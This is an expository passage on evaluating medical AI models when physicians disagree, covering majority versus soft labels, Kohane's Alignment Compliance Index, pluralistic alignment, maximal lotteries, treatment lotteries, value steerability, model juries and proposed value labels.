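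Suppose all 25 physicians on a panel consider both holding and discharging a patient acceptable, but the survey makes them pick one, and 18 pick holding. A model that recommends discharge then scores zero against the majority label, although no physician would object to its advice.

Changing only the labels can also change the winner. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025), researchers evaluated models on skin images and chest X-rays that several people had labelled. They calculated the area under the curve in the usual way, with majority labels, and again with the share of raters who saw the finding. In the second version, an image that two of three radiologists call positive counts as two-thirds positive and one-third negative. If p is an image's positive share, the area is

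Σ p_j(1 − p_i)/(Σ p × Σ(1 − p)),

where the first sum covers every pair in which the model ranks image j above image i, and the other two cover all images.

For collapsed lungs in one set of X-rays, the network EfficientNet-b0 scored higher than the network VGG-16 on majority labels, by 0.958 to 0.928. When the models were evaluated against the share of raters who chose each label, VGG-16 scored higher, by 0.924 to 0.903. On a public leaderboard for enlarged hearts, the same switch moved the leading model to sixth place and the fourth-placed model to first, though those two models were only 0.004 apart under either method.

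Lionetti and colleagues also redrew each image's labels at random 1,000 times to see how stable the rankings were. The shares gave significantly more stable rankings than majority labels in three of nine tasks for the area under the curve, and in eight of nine for average precision, which emphasises the images a model ranks highest. This is a good reason to use the shares, though a stable ranking can still be wrong.

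Majority labels can also make every model's performance look better than it is. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* that ignoring uncertainty in dermatologists' labels led to overestimates of performance.

### One clinician as the standard

In July 2024, Kohane ran an early test of models' triage decisions. GPT-4o wrote 1,800 short patient descriptions. Kohane drew 200 random pairs from them and decided alone, without a panel, which patient in each pair a doctor should see first. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged the 200 pairs three times, then three more times after reading Kohane's decisions on another 100 pairs.

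To measure the effect of the examples, Kohane introduced the Alignment Compliance Index, or ACI:

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before).

C is the model's average agreement with the standard, here Kohane's decisions, and P is the average agreement between pairs of the model's own runs. Kohane measured both with Cohen's kappa and set λ to 1, which weights them equally. The index can then range from −4 to 4.

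| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Kohane before examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with Kohane after examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between runs before examples | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Agreement between runs after examples | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| ACI | 0.42 | −0.34 | −0.37 |

The examples seem to have helped one model and harmed the other two. But there were only three runs, and before the examples GPT-4o's kappa had a standard deviation of 0.17 across them, so its rise of 0.09 is weak evidence that it learned Kohane's priorities.

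Most of GPT-4o's index came from consistency. In another of Kohane's tests, GPT-4o was told to choose the patient who would gain more quality-adjusted life years, and it gave identical answers in all three runs. Its ACI was 1.07, the highest in the study, although its agreement with Kohane had fallen from 0.17 to 0.09. A model can therefore get a high ACI by consistently making decisions the clinician rejects, so anyone using the index should report its two parts separately.

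Kohane also tested what happens when the standard changes. The models compared patients from three groups: those with mild chronic conditions, serious conditions that don't usually shorten life, or life-shortening diseases such as heart failure. The original standard gave priority to patients in the more serious group. Kohane then made one change, giving priority to every patient with eye pain.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
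|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before examples, original standard | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Agreement before examples, eye pain first | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| ACI, original standard | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| ACI, eye pain first | −0.48 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The models' ranking by ACI reversed, with GPT-4o falling from first to last and Gemini rising from last to first. Their ranking by agreement stayed the same, but the agreement scores fell sharply. Claude had matched the original standard perfectly and gave the same answers in every run, so the new standard alone caused its drop to 0.31. With only 20 comparisons, the exact numbers mean little, but the experiment shows that a model can look excellent or poor depending on one preference of the person who sets the standard.

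The study had no second clinician, so nobody knows whether a colleague would have agreed with Kohane more than the models did. The physicians on Chandak and colleagues' panel agreed with one another about as weakly as the models agreed with Kohane, but the panel's dilemmas had been chosen to be divisive. Kohane concludes that researchers should evaluate models against several standards.

### Two studies of medical ethics

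A panel reduces dependence on one person, but a single agreement score can still leave out a great deal. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B wrote 1,248 multiple-choice questions on topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual. Each model answered all the questions, and 12 physicians answered a random tenth. The models agreed with one another 76.8 percent of the time, the physicians with one another 55.9 percent, and physicians with models 57.9 percent.

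Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' consistency might make them useful as ethics consultants. They also acknowledge the opposite reading, that physicians disagree because conflicting values can be equally legitimate. The figures give little support for using models as consultants. Three models trained on similar text could agree because they share tendencies, and the models also wrote the questions. A patient who sought a second opinion from another model would usually get the first opinion again and might mistake it for confirmation.

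The average also hides where the disagreement lies. On some questions about adolescents seeking confidential advice on sexual health, all the models favoured strict confidentiality, while a minority of physicians would have made exceptions when the patient or someone else was at risk. An agreement rate of 57.9 percent doesn't show whether the models miss this minority's concern every time or disagree with physicians more or less at random.

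Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, tried to make models agree more with a panel of five physicians. They wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy and used the panel's majority answer as the standard. Cohen's kappa with this standard was initially 0 for Gemini 1.5, 0.14 for Llama 3.1 and 0.32 for GPT-4o. The researchers then reworded questions, added examples and tried other prompting techniques until they could not remove any more differences. The kappas rose to 0.73, 0.82 and 0.77, respectively.

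The improvement is large, but the researchers measured it on the same 44 cases they used to tune the prompts. The result therefore shows that prompts can make a model reproduce a panel's known answers, but not whether the model would agree with the panel on a new case.

Some of the changes also corrected mistakes instead of changing values. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with an elbow fracture that needs surgery but isn't an emergency. Gemini at first said that the surgeon could go ahead. After the researchers reworded the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini answered that her guardians had to consent. A doctor who knew the rules on consent would probably have said the same whatever weight they gave to autonomy. Another case, about a 79-year-old man with chest pain who refuses to go to hospital, comes much closer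 to a conflict of values, but each case counts as one point.

The consensus also doesn't show how the physicians' votes were split. The kappa among the physicians was 0.77, which implies that about 88 percent of pairs of votes matched if "yes" and "no" were equally common. In that case, between 8 and 13 of the 44 cases had at least one dissenter, depending on how many votes were 4 to 1 and how many 3 to 2. After tuning, each model still differed from the consensus on four to six cases. Those differences might be harmless if the cases had divided the physicians, but much more worrying if all five had agreed, and the final kappas would be the same either way.

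### When a single standard is reasonable

These problems shrink as a panel approaches unanimity. If 24 of 25 physicians would hold a patient, a model that always recommends holding scores 100 percent against the majority label and 96 percent against a random physician. A model that recommends each option as often as the panel does scores 92 percent against a random physician. An evaluator would reach much the same conclusion from any of these figures, and would have good reason to question a model that recommended discharge.

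Bonagiri and colleagues found this pattern in ConvAbuse, a dataset in which people rated abuse in conversations with chatbots. The raters were unanimous on 78.4 percent of items, and majority voting ranked the systems in the same order as the more elaborate methods. The test was easy because there were only two systems to rank, but the reasoning is sound, since the choice of aggregation rule makes little difference when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

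Near-unanimous cases can also reveal failures that divided cases hide. Elangovan and colleagues compared models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority label of five other radiologists as the standard. The table shows accuracy at spotting medical devices such as pacemakers.

| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
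| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

A test of only the most disputed X-rays would have suggested that Gemini 3 was nearly as good as a radiologist. For several findings, the older Gemini 2.5 even appeared better than Gemini 3 on cases with a 3 to 2 split, although it was worse on unanimous ones.

The argument also applies to value judgements, but agreement on them is weaker evidence of being right. Radiologists who all see a pacemaker are almost certainly right, while physicians who all override a refusal may share a professional prejudice or agree for incompatible reasons. Near-unanimity is therefore a good reason to ask a model's developer why the model disagrees, but a weaker reason to train the model until it agrees.

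### Reporting results by level of agreement

Evaluators can group the cases by how much the panel agreed and report each group separately, rather than apply one standard to every case or have none. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this for tests on which even experts score poorly. Suppose two models and a typical physician judge 50 cases, and an evaluator counts how often each matches the panel's majority.

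| Size of the majority | Cases | Model A | Model B | Typical physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 25 of 25 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| 18 to 22 of 25 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 13 to 17 of 25 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| All cases | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three score 80 percent overall. But model B contradicted a nearly unanimous panel six times, and reached the same score by matching the majority more often in close votes. A hospital should read those six cases before using model B. Model A matched the majority in eight of the 15 closest votes, which is not a weakness, because a physician does about as well and both answers in those cases had plenty of support.

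The physician's column is essential because it shows what score to expect from a competent person. The physicians in it should come from outside the panel, as Elangovan and colleagues' three radiologists did, because a physician who helps form a majority is more likely to match it.

A model's results can look quite different once an evaluator splits them by how much the reference panel agreed. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) compared an AI model with dermatologists on whether the right skin condition was among their top three suggestions. In one group of patients, the dermatologists led by 92 to 82 percent where all three members of the reference panel agreed. The two were level at 75 percent where two of the three agreed, and almost level where all three differed, with the dermatologists at 62 percent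 and the model at 63 percent. In another group of patients, the dermatologists led by at least 11 points at every level of agreement.

Grouping the cases also shows trade-offs in training. *What Majority Labels Hide* reports that models trained on soft labels matched raters better on contested comments and worse on unanimous ones, probably because their predictions had moved towards the middle of the scale. In a single average, the gain and the loss would largely cancel out. The difference matters to a hospital, because becoming less certain improves a model on a dilemma that splits clinicians 13 to 12 but makes it more dangerous in an obvious emergency.

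Scores based on few positive cases need careful interpretation. Elangovan and colleagues report that Gemini 3 and the radiologists had similar F1 scores for detecting enlarged hearts overall (0.66 and 0.68), but very different scores on X-rays with unanimous labels (0.35 and 0.70). Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few errors could account for much of the gap.

Small panels cause a different problem because they can be unanimous by chance. If 72 percent of all physicians would hold a patient, a random panel of five will vote unanimously to hold about 19 percent of the time, and two random physicians will agree about 60 percent of the time. A panel of 25 would be unanimous less than once in 3,000 tries. Most HealthBench cases had just two graders, so their agreement is weak evidence about how many other physicians would object.

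## Ways to use the judgements without reducing them to one answer

Developers can use the 18 to 7 vote without making a model choose the majority's side every time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.
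- A steerably pluralistic model, when given a question and a value or perspective, produces an answer that faithfully reflects that value or perspective.
- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are.

For the psychiatric patient, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the case for holding him and the case for discharging him. A steerable model would recommend discharge if told to prioritize refusals and a hold if told to prioritize survival. A distributional model would recommend a hold 72 percent of the time and discharge the other 28 percent.

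### Presenting every reasonable answer

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add other restrictions, such as safety rules. Both options easily qualify in an 18 to 7 split, but a less popular answer might not. If 10 percent of all physicians favoured some third option, about 7 percent of random panels of 25 would include nobody who chose it. A popularity test would also exclude a lone dissenter with a good argument, so somebody has to decide which answers count.

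Listing answers side by side can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, so the model could add that 18 of 25 physicians would hold the patient. A psychiatrist would learn more from this than from the RAND method's rating of "uncertain", but would still have to decide whether to hold the patient.

Current models seldom leave that decision open. Even when Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of responses recommended one option. The prompts still listed two recommendations, which the models may have taken as a request to pick one.

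### Identical patients, opposite advice

If two men with identical notes and reasons for refusing care arrive at a hospital, there is about a 40 percent chance (2 × 0.72 × 0.28) that a distributional model will recommend holding one and discharging the other. The hospital could give the man it held no reason except chance. A relative who asked the model three times would have a 63 percent chance of getting "discharge" at least once. The hospital could prevent that by making only one draw per patient, but the two men could still be treated differently.

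The main argument for a single training target was that like cases should be treated alike, and this also counts against the distributional model. Its defenders can reply that patients already meet different doctors. If two similar men each saw a different physician from the panel, those physicians would disagree 42 percent of the time. A uniform answer would end this variation only by giving every patient the view of the 18 physicians, so no patient would hear the view of the other seven.

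A physician who discharges one of the men can at least explain why, and would probably give similar reasons for the next patient. A model could imitate this by randomly drawing a whole set of values instead of a single answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to train several reward models that each give consistent advice and together reproduce the population's vote shares. The man would then get a coherent explanation, but which one he got would still depend on chance.

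The stronger argument against the draw is that it doesn't match the minority's advice to the patients who would want it. Suppose 28 percent of patients share the seven physicians' priorities and the rest share those of the 18. Always recommending a hold gives 28 percent of patients the wrong advice by their own priorities, while drawing at random gives 40 percent the wrong advice. Variation between doctors has the same defect, so the fact that doctors already vary is a poor reason to build more variation into a model.

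A distributional model is more useful for predicting what a group would say, for example when planning a survey. Even then, it can match the group's overall answers while misrepresenting its subgroups. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), 80 percent of one subgroup and 20 percent of another, equally large one choose an option. A model that reverses these figures still predicts the correct overall share of 50 percent. Someone must therefore choose which subgroups the model has to match separately.

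Models don't reproduce human variation by default. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people with eight models on 14 choices between kidney patients. People gave an answer other than the most common one 17.3 percent of the time, while repeated runs of the models did so 0.2 to 6.2 percent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues found that training models to follow human preferences usually moved the models' answers further from the distribution of survey answers.

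### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery also uses chance, but only when no option beats all the others. Suppose a patient with advanced heart failure wants to go home, and the 25 physicians consider sending him home, operating, or keeping him on the ward with drugs. Nine rank the options home, operation, ward; seven rank them operation, ward, home; and the other nine, ward, home, operation.

Home beats the operation 18 to 7, the operation beats the ward 16 to 9, and the ward beats home 16 to 9. These votes form a Condorcet cycle, like the earlier one among three values. The maximal lottery depends on the winning margins, which are 11, 7 and 7 votes.

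| | Margin against home | Margin against operation | Margin against ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | +11 | −7 |
| Operation | −11 | 0 | +7 |
| Ward | +7 | −7 | 0 |

A lottery over the three options is maximal if its margin against every option, averaged over the options it might draw, is zero or more. A lottery that gives each option a one-third chance is not maximal. Its average margin against home is (0 − 11 + 7)/3, or −1.33 votes, so the physicians on average prefer home to the lottery.

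Let h, o and w be the probabilities of home, the operation and the ward. The lottery breaks even against all three options when

- 7w − 11o = 0 (against home),
- 11h − 7w = 0 (against the operation),
- 7o − 7h = 0 (against the ward).

The last equation makes h and o equal, and the first makes w 11/7 times as large as o. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, home and the operation each get 28 percent and the ward gets 44 percent. The ward gets the most because home's large win over the operation makes home a strong choice for the opponent, and the ward is the option that beats home.

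If one option beats each of the others, a maximal lottery always selects it. A lottery that sometimes drew another option would lose to the winner on average, because it would tie when it drew the winner and lose when it drew anything else. With only two options, a maximal lottery would therefore always select holding the psychiatric patient, whether the vote was 18 to 7 or 13 to 12. It resolves cycles without an arbitrary tie-break, but it doesn't give minorities a share of the answers.

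A small change in the votes can also have a large effect. Suppose three of the seven physicians who rank home last move it above the ward. The ward's lead over home falls to 13 to 12, and the ward's probability rises to 58 percent. If a fourth does the same, home beats both alternatives, and the ward's probability falls to zero.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. Developers estimate how often people prefer one answer to another, instead of fitting one reward to each answer. They then train the model against versions of itself to find a way of answering that no alternative would beat on average. In practice, they also penalise drift from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an answer can affect a maximal lottery, although exact copies don't. Developers must still decide whose preferences to use and which answers to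 compare.

### Lotteries for scarce treatment

Choosing at random is easier to defend when two patients need the same bed, because one of them must go without. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. On his account, a patient has a claim to a treatment if there is a reason of fairness to give it to them, such as their need for it. Always choosing the patient with the slightly stronger claim gives the other's claim no weight. Broome therefore proposes a lottery that gives every patient with a claim some chance, and those with stronger claims a better chance.

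If patient i has a claim of strength c_i, one such lottery gives that patient a probability of

c_i / Σ c_j,

where the sum covers all the patients. For several beds, the hospital repeats the draw among those who remain. Suppose a hospital measures claims only by how much the bed would improve a patient's chance of survival. If the bed adds 45 percentage points for one patient and 40 for another, their chances of getting it are 53 and 47 percent. The expected gain is 42.6 points, only slightly less than the 45 from always choosing the first patient. If the bed would add 60 points for one and 20 for the other, the lottery reduces the expected gain from 60 to 50. Its cost in lives is therefore much easier to accept when the claims are close.

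Medical guidance has used a similar distinction. According to *Lottery or Triage?*, health systems have rarely used lotteries, but prominent guidance early in the COVID-19 pandemic recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a lottery with unequal chances of receiving the treatment.

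Jain and colleagues give a further reason for using chance when several institutions use the same algorithm. A patient ranked just below the cutoff loses everywhere, even if the prediction behind the ranking is doubtful. If that patient had an even chance in each of five independent draws, the risk of losing all five would be about 3 percent.

These arguments don't support a lottery weighted by physicians' votes. If all 25 physicians think one patient's claim is very slightly stronger, the vote is 25 to 0 and a distributional model always gives that patient the bed. Broome's lottery would give the other patient an almost 50% chance, because it depends on the strength of the claims, which votes don't measure. Somebody also has to decide what gives a patient a claim, such as need, waiting time or having young children.

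Holding one psychiatric patient doesn't usually prevent the hospital from discharging another, so advice to individuals involves no scarce good for a lottery to allocate. Each patient can receive the advice that suits his own circumstances and values. A ward with only one bed might be an exception.

People sometimes want to leave a hard allocation to chance. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as an alternative to choosing between two kidney patients, the models rarely selected it, and did so far less often than people. Training smaller models on people's decisions made them select it more often, but over 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient.

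### Following the patient's own values

A model that follows a patient's stated values avoids much of the objection to a population reference, because it doesn't have to impose the majority's priorities or pick another person's at random. The panel's judgements are then needed mainly to set defaults and decide which options a hospital may offer. Wu and Bodhwani also treat personalisation and representing a population separately, since success at one doesn't show success at the other.

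It matters that the model asks patients about their values, rather than the developer inferring them from age, sex or religion, because Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond to such labels with stereotypes. Patients may also have no settled view, and a conversation with a model could then shape the values it is supposed to follow. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may also reinforce what users already believe.

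The psychiatric patient is a harder case because he refuses care tonight, but last year, when he was well, he may have asked his doctors to protect him in a crisis. If his doctors disagree about whether he has the capacity to refuse, telling a model that he values liberty above safety assumes that he has that capacity. A relative or an earlier written statement may help, but somebody must decide which evidence of his wishes counts.

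Following each patient's values doesn't help decide between two patients who want the same bed. A similar problem arises when other people share the cost of a patient's care. For example, a man with lower back pain may want an MRI scan to rule out a rare disease. His values are relevant to how much reassurance the scan would give him, but they can't determine how much others should pay for it.

Hospitals must also decide which values people may ask a model to adopt. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software for steering models' decisions, including in triage cases that involve attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (what people deserve). In one case, the unsteered model treats a thief first because the thief has the more serious injuries. A hospital could reasonably forbid users to change that decision by asking the model to reward good character.

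### Whether medical models can be steered

The most direct evidence comes from a small pilot, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), which gave four models one cancer case and one heart case. Each case was presented with 12 different statements of a patient's values, such as putting quality of life above length of life, and once with no stated preference. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). For eight of the statements, Basu had specified in advance which way the rating should move.

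| | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 63% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but usually changed their recommendations only modestly. Basu describes the changes as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum possible, but the study's own formula, which divides the change by 4 points, gives 13 to 27 percent. A small change isn't always a failure, because a model may already recommend the cautious treatment a patient wants. The models also produced the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked whether a one-point change meant a different treatment.

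Basu then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Only two increased the share of statements that moved its recommendation in the right direction, from four of eight (50 percent) to five (62.5 percent). Asking the model to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the average change. This is weak evidence about any particular prompt, but it is a good reason to test whether recommendations change, not just whether the explanation mentions the patient.

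Larger tests often miss that distinction. *VITAL* (2025) is a health benchmark with 13,601 situations involving values and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) measures steerability on VITAL by checking whether the final response reflects the requested attribute. *VISPA* (2026), which proposes a way to select and activate values inside a model, does the same. A written answer could pass by discussing autonomy at length without changing its advice to the patient.

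Examples of a person's past choices don't yet seem a reliable substitute for stated values. Dickerson and colleagues report that models shown a few of one person's kidney decisions failed to recover that person's preferences. Training one model on 30 decisions from each of 132 people worked better, raising its accuracy on their other decisions from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree. But the training prompts described only the kidney patients, not the person choosing, so the model could learn only what the group tended to do.

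A model's priorities can also change without anyone intending it. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models selected autonomy and beneficence more often when an individual or a medical team was deciding than when a committee was. Some difference may be appropriate, because committees often allocate shared resources. But a hospital that sets a model's values in one context can't assume they will stay the same in another.

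On current evidence, medical models can be steered somewhat, but not reliably enough for patients to assume the advice follows their stated values. Stating cost ratios worked well for some models in Yamin and colleagues' tests, so success probably depends on the model and on how precisely someone can express the values.

### Panels of several models

A hospital could instead consult several models with different priorities, which Chandak and colleagues call a multi-model jury. If the models disagree about the psychiatric patient, the psychiatrist at least learns that the decision is contested.

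A jury's result depends on which models are in it. GPT 5.2, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 all gave autonomy less than 9 percent of the weight in Chandak and colleagues' profiles. If those three agreed to override a refusal, their agreement would be weak evidence of what physicians think. In a jury of five, they could outvote Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which gave autonomy more weight. The hospital must therefore choose the members and their voting weights. It must also decide whether to report how the votes split or only the winning answer, which would be another majority label.

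Using more models doesn't guarantee a wider range of values. *VITAL* compared ordinary prompting with ModPlural, a method in which several language models collaborate. Ordinary prompting covered more of the relevant values and was generally better at steering, though ModPlural did relatively better at matching the distribution of human answers. Running several models also takes more time and money.

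Sorensen and colleagues describe juries of people, whose members each score an answer. A welfare function then combines the scores. For positive scores j₁ to jₙ, one family of these functions is

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where a larger α gives more weight to the lowest scores. At α = 0, w is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 the geometric mean takes the formula's place. Suppose 18 jurors score a hold at 0.9 and seven score it at 0.1, while all 25 score a voluntary overnight stay at 0.6. The hold wins at α = 0, by 0.68 to 0.60, but the overnight stay wins at α = 1, by 0.60 to 0.49.

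Someone has to choose α and think of compromises such as the overnight stay. Chandak and colleagues designed their cases to avoid an obvious third option, which makes the physicians' choices easier to compare but means the votes can't reveal such a compromise.

### Value labels

Kohane, Wolf and their co-authors proposed "Values In the Model" labels, which would show users how a model's choices compare with those of different groups, without combining the judgements into advice. Basu likens them to the nutritional labels on food. The University of Minnesota cites *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a paper in the journal NEJM AI, as the source of the proposal.

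The labels would draw on a large library of clinical vignettes in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would help validate the vignettes, and each group's answers would form a separate distribution. For the psychiatric case, a label could show that a model always recommends a hold, as 72 percent of the physicians would, and give the share of former patients who would agree. It would also separate values about an individual's care from values about money and shared resources. A hospital paid for each procedure and an insurer might both have defensible reasons for their advice about the man's MRI scan, but he would have reason to want to know which of them had shaped the advice he received.

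A short label would require aggregating the results further. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation at 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so one average could mislead patients with either condition. A single autonomy score would depend on the mix of vignettes, as a pooled profile does. Separate results for each type of decision would be more informative, though harder to read. The vignettes in the library would need to be replaced regularly, because developers may train later models on published ones.

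The organisation issuing the labels would have to choose the vignettes, the groups and the people who answer for each group. A hospital would then decide whether the differences between its own patients' judgements and a model's were acceptable. Patients may have little say in which model the hospital buys, so the label would help them most if they could see it before acting on the model's advice and could ask a clinician to reconsider the decision.
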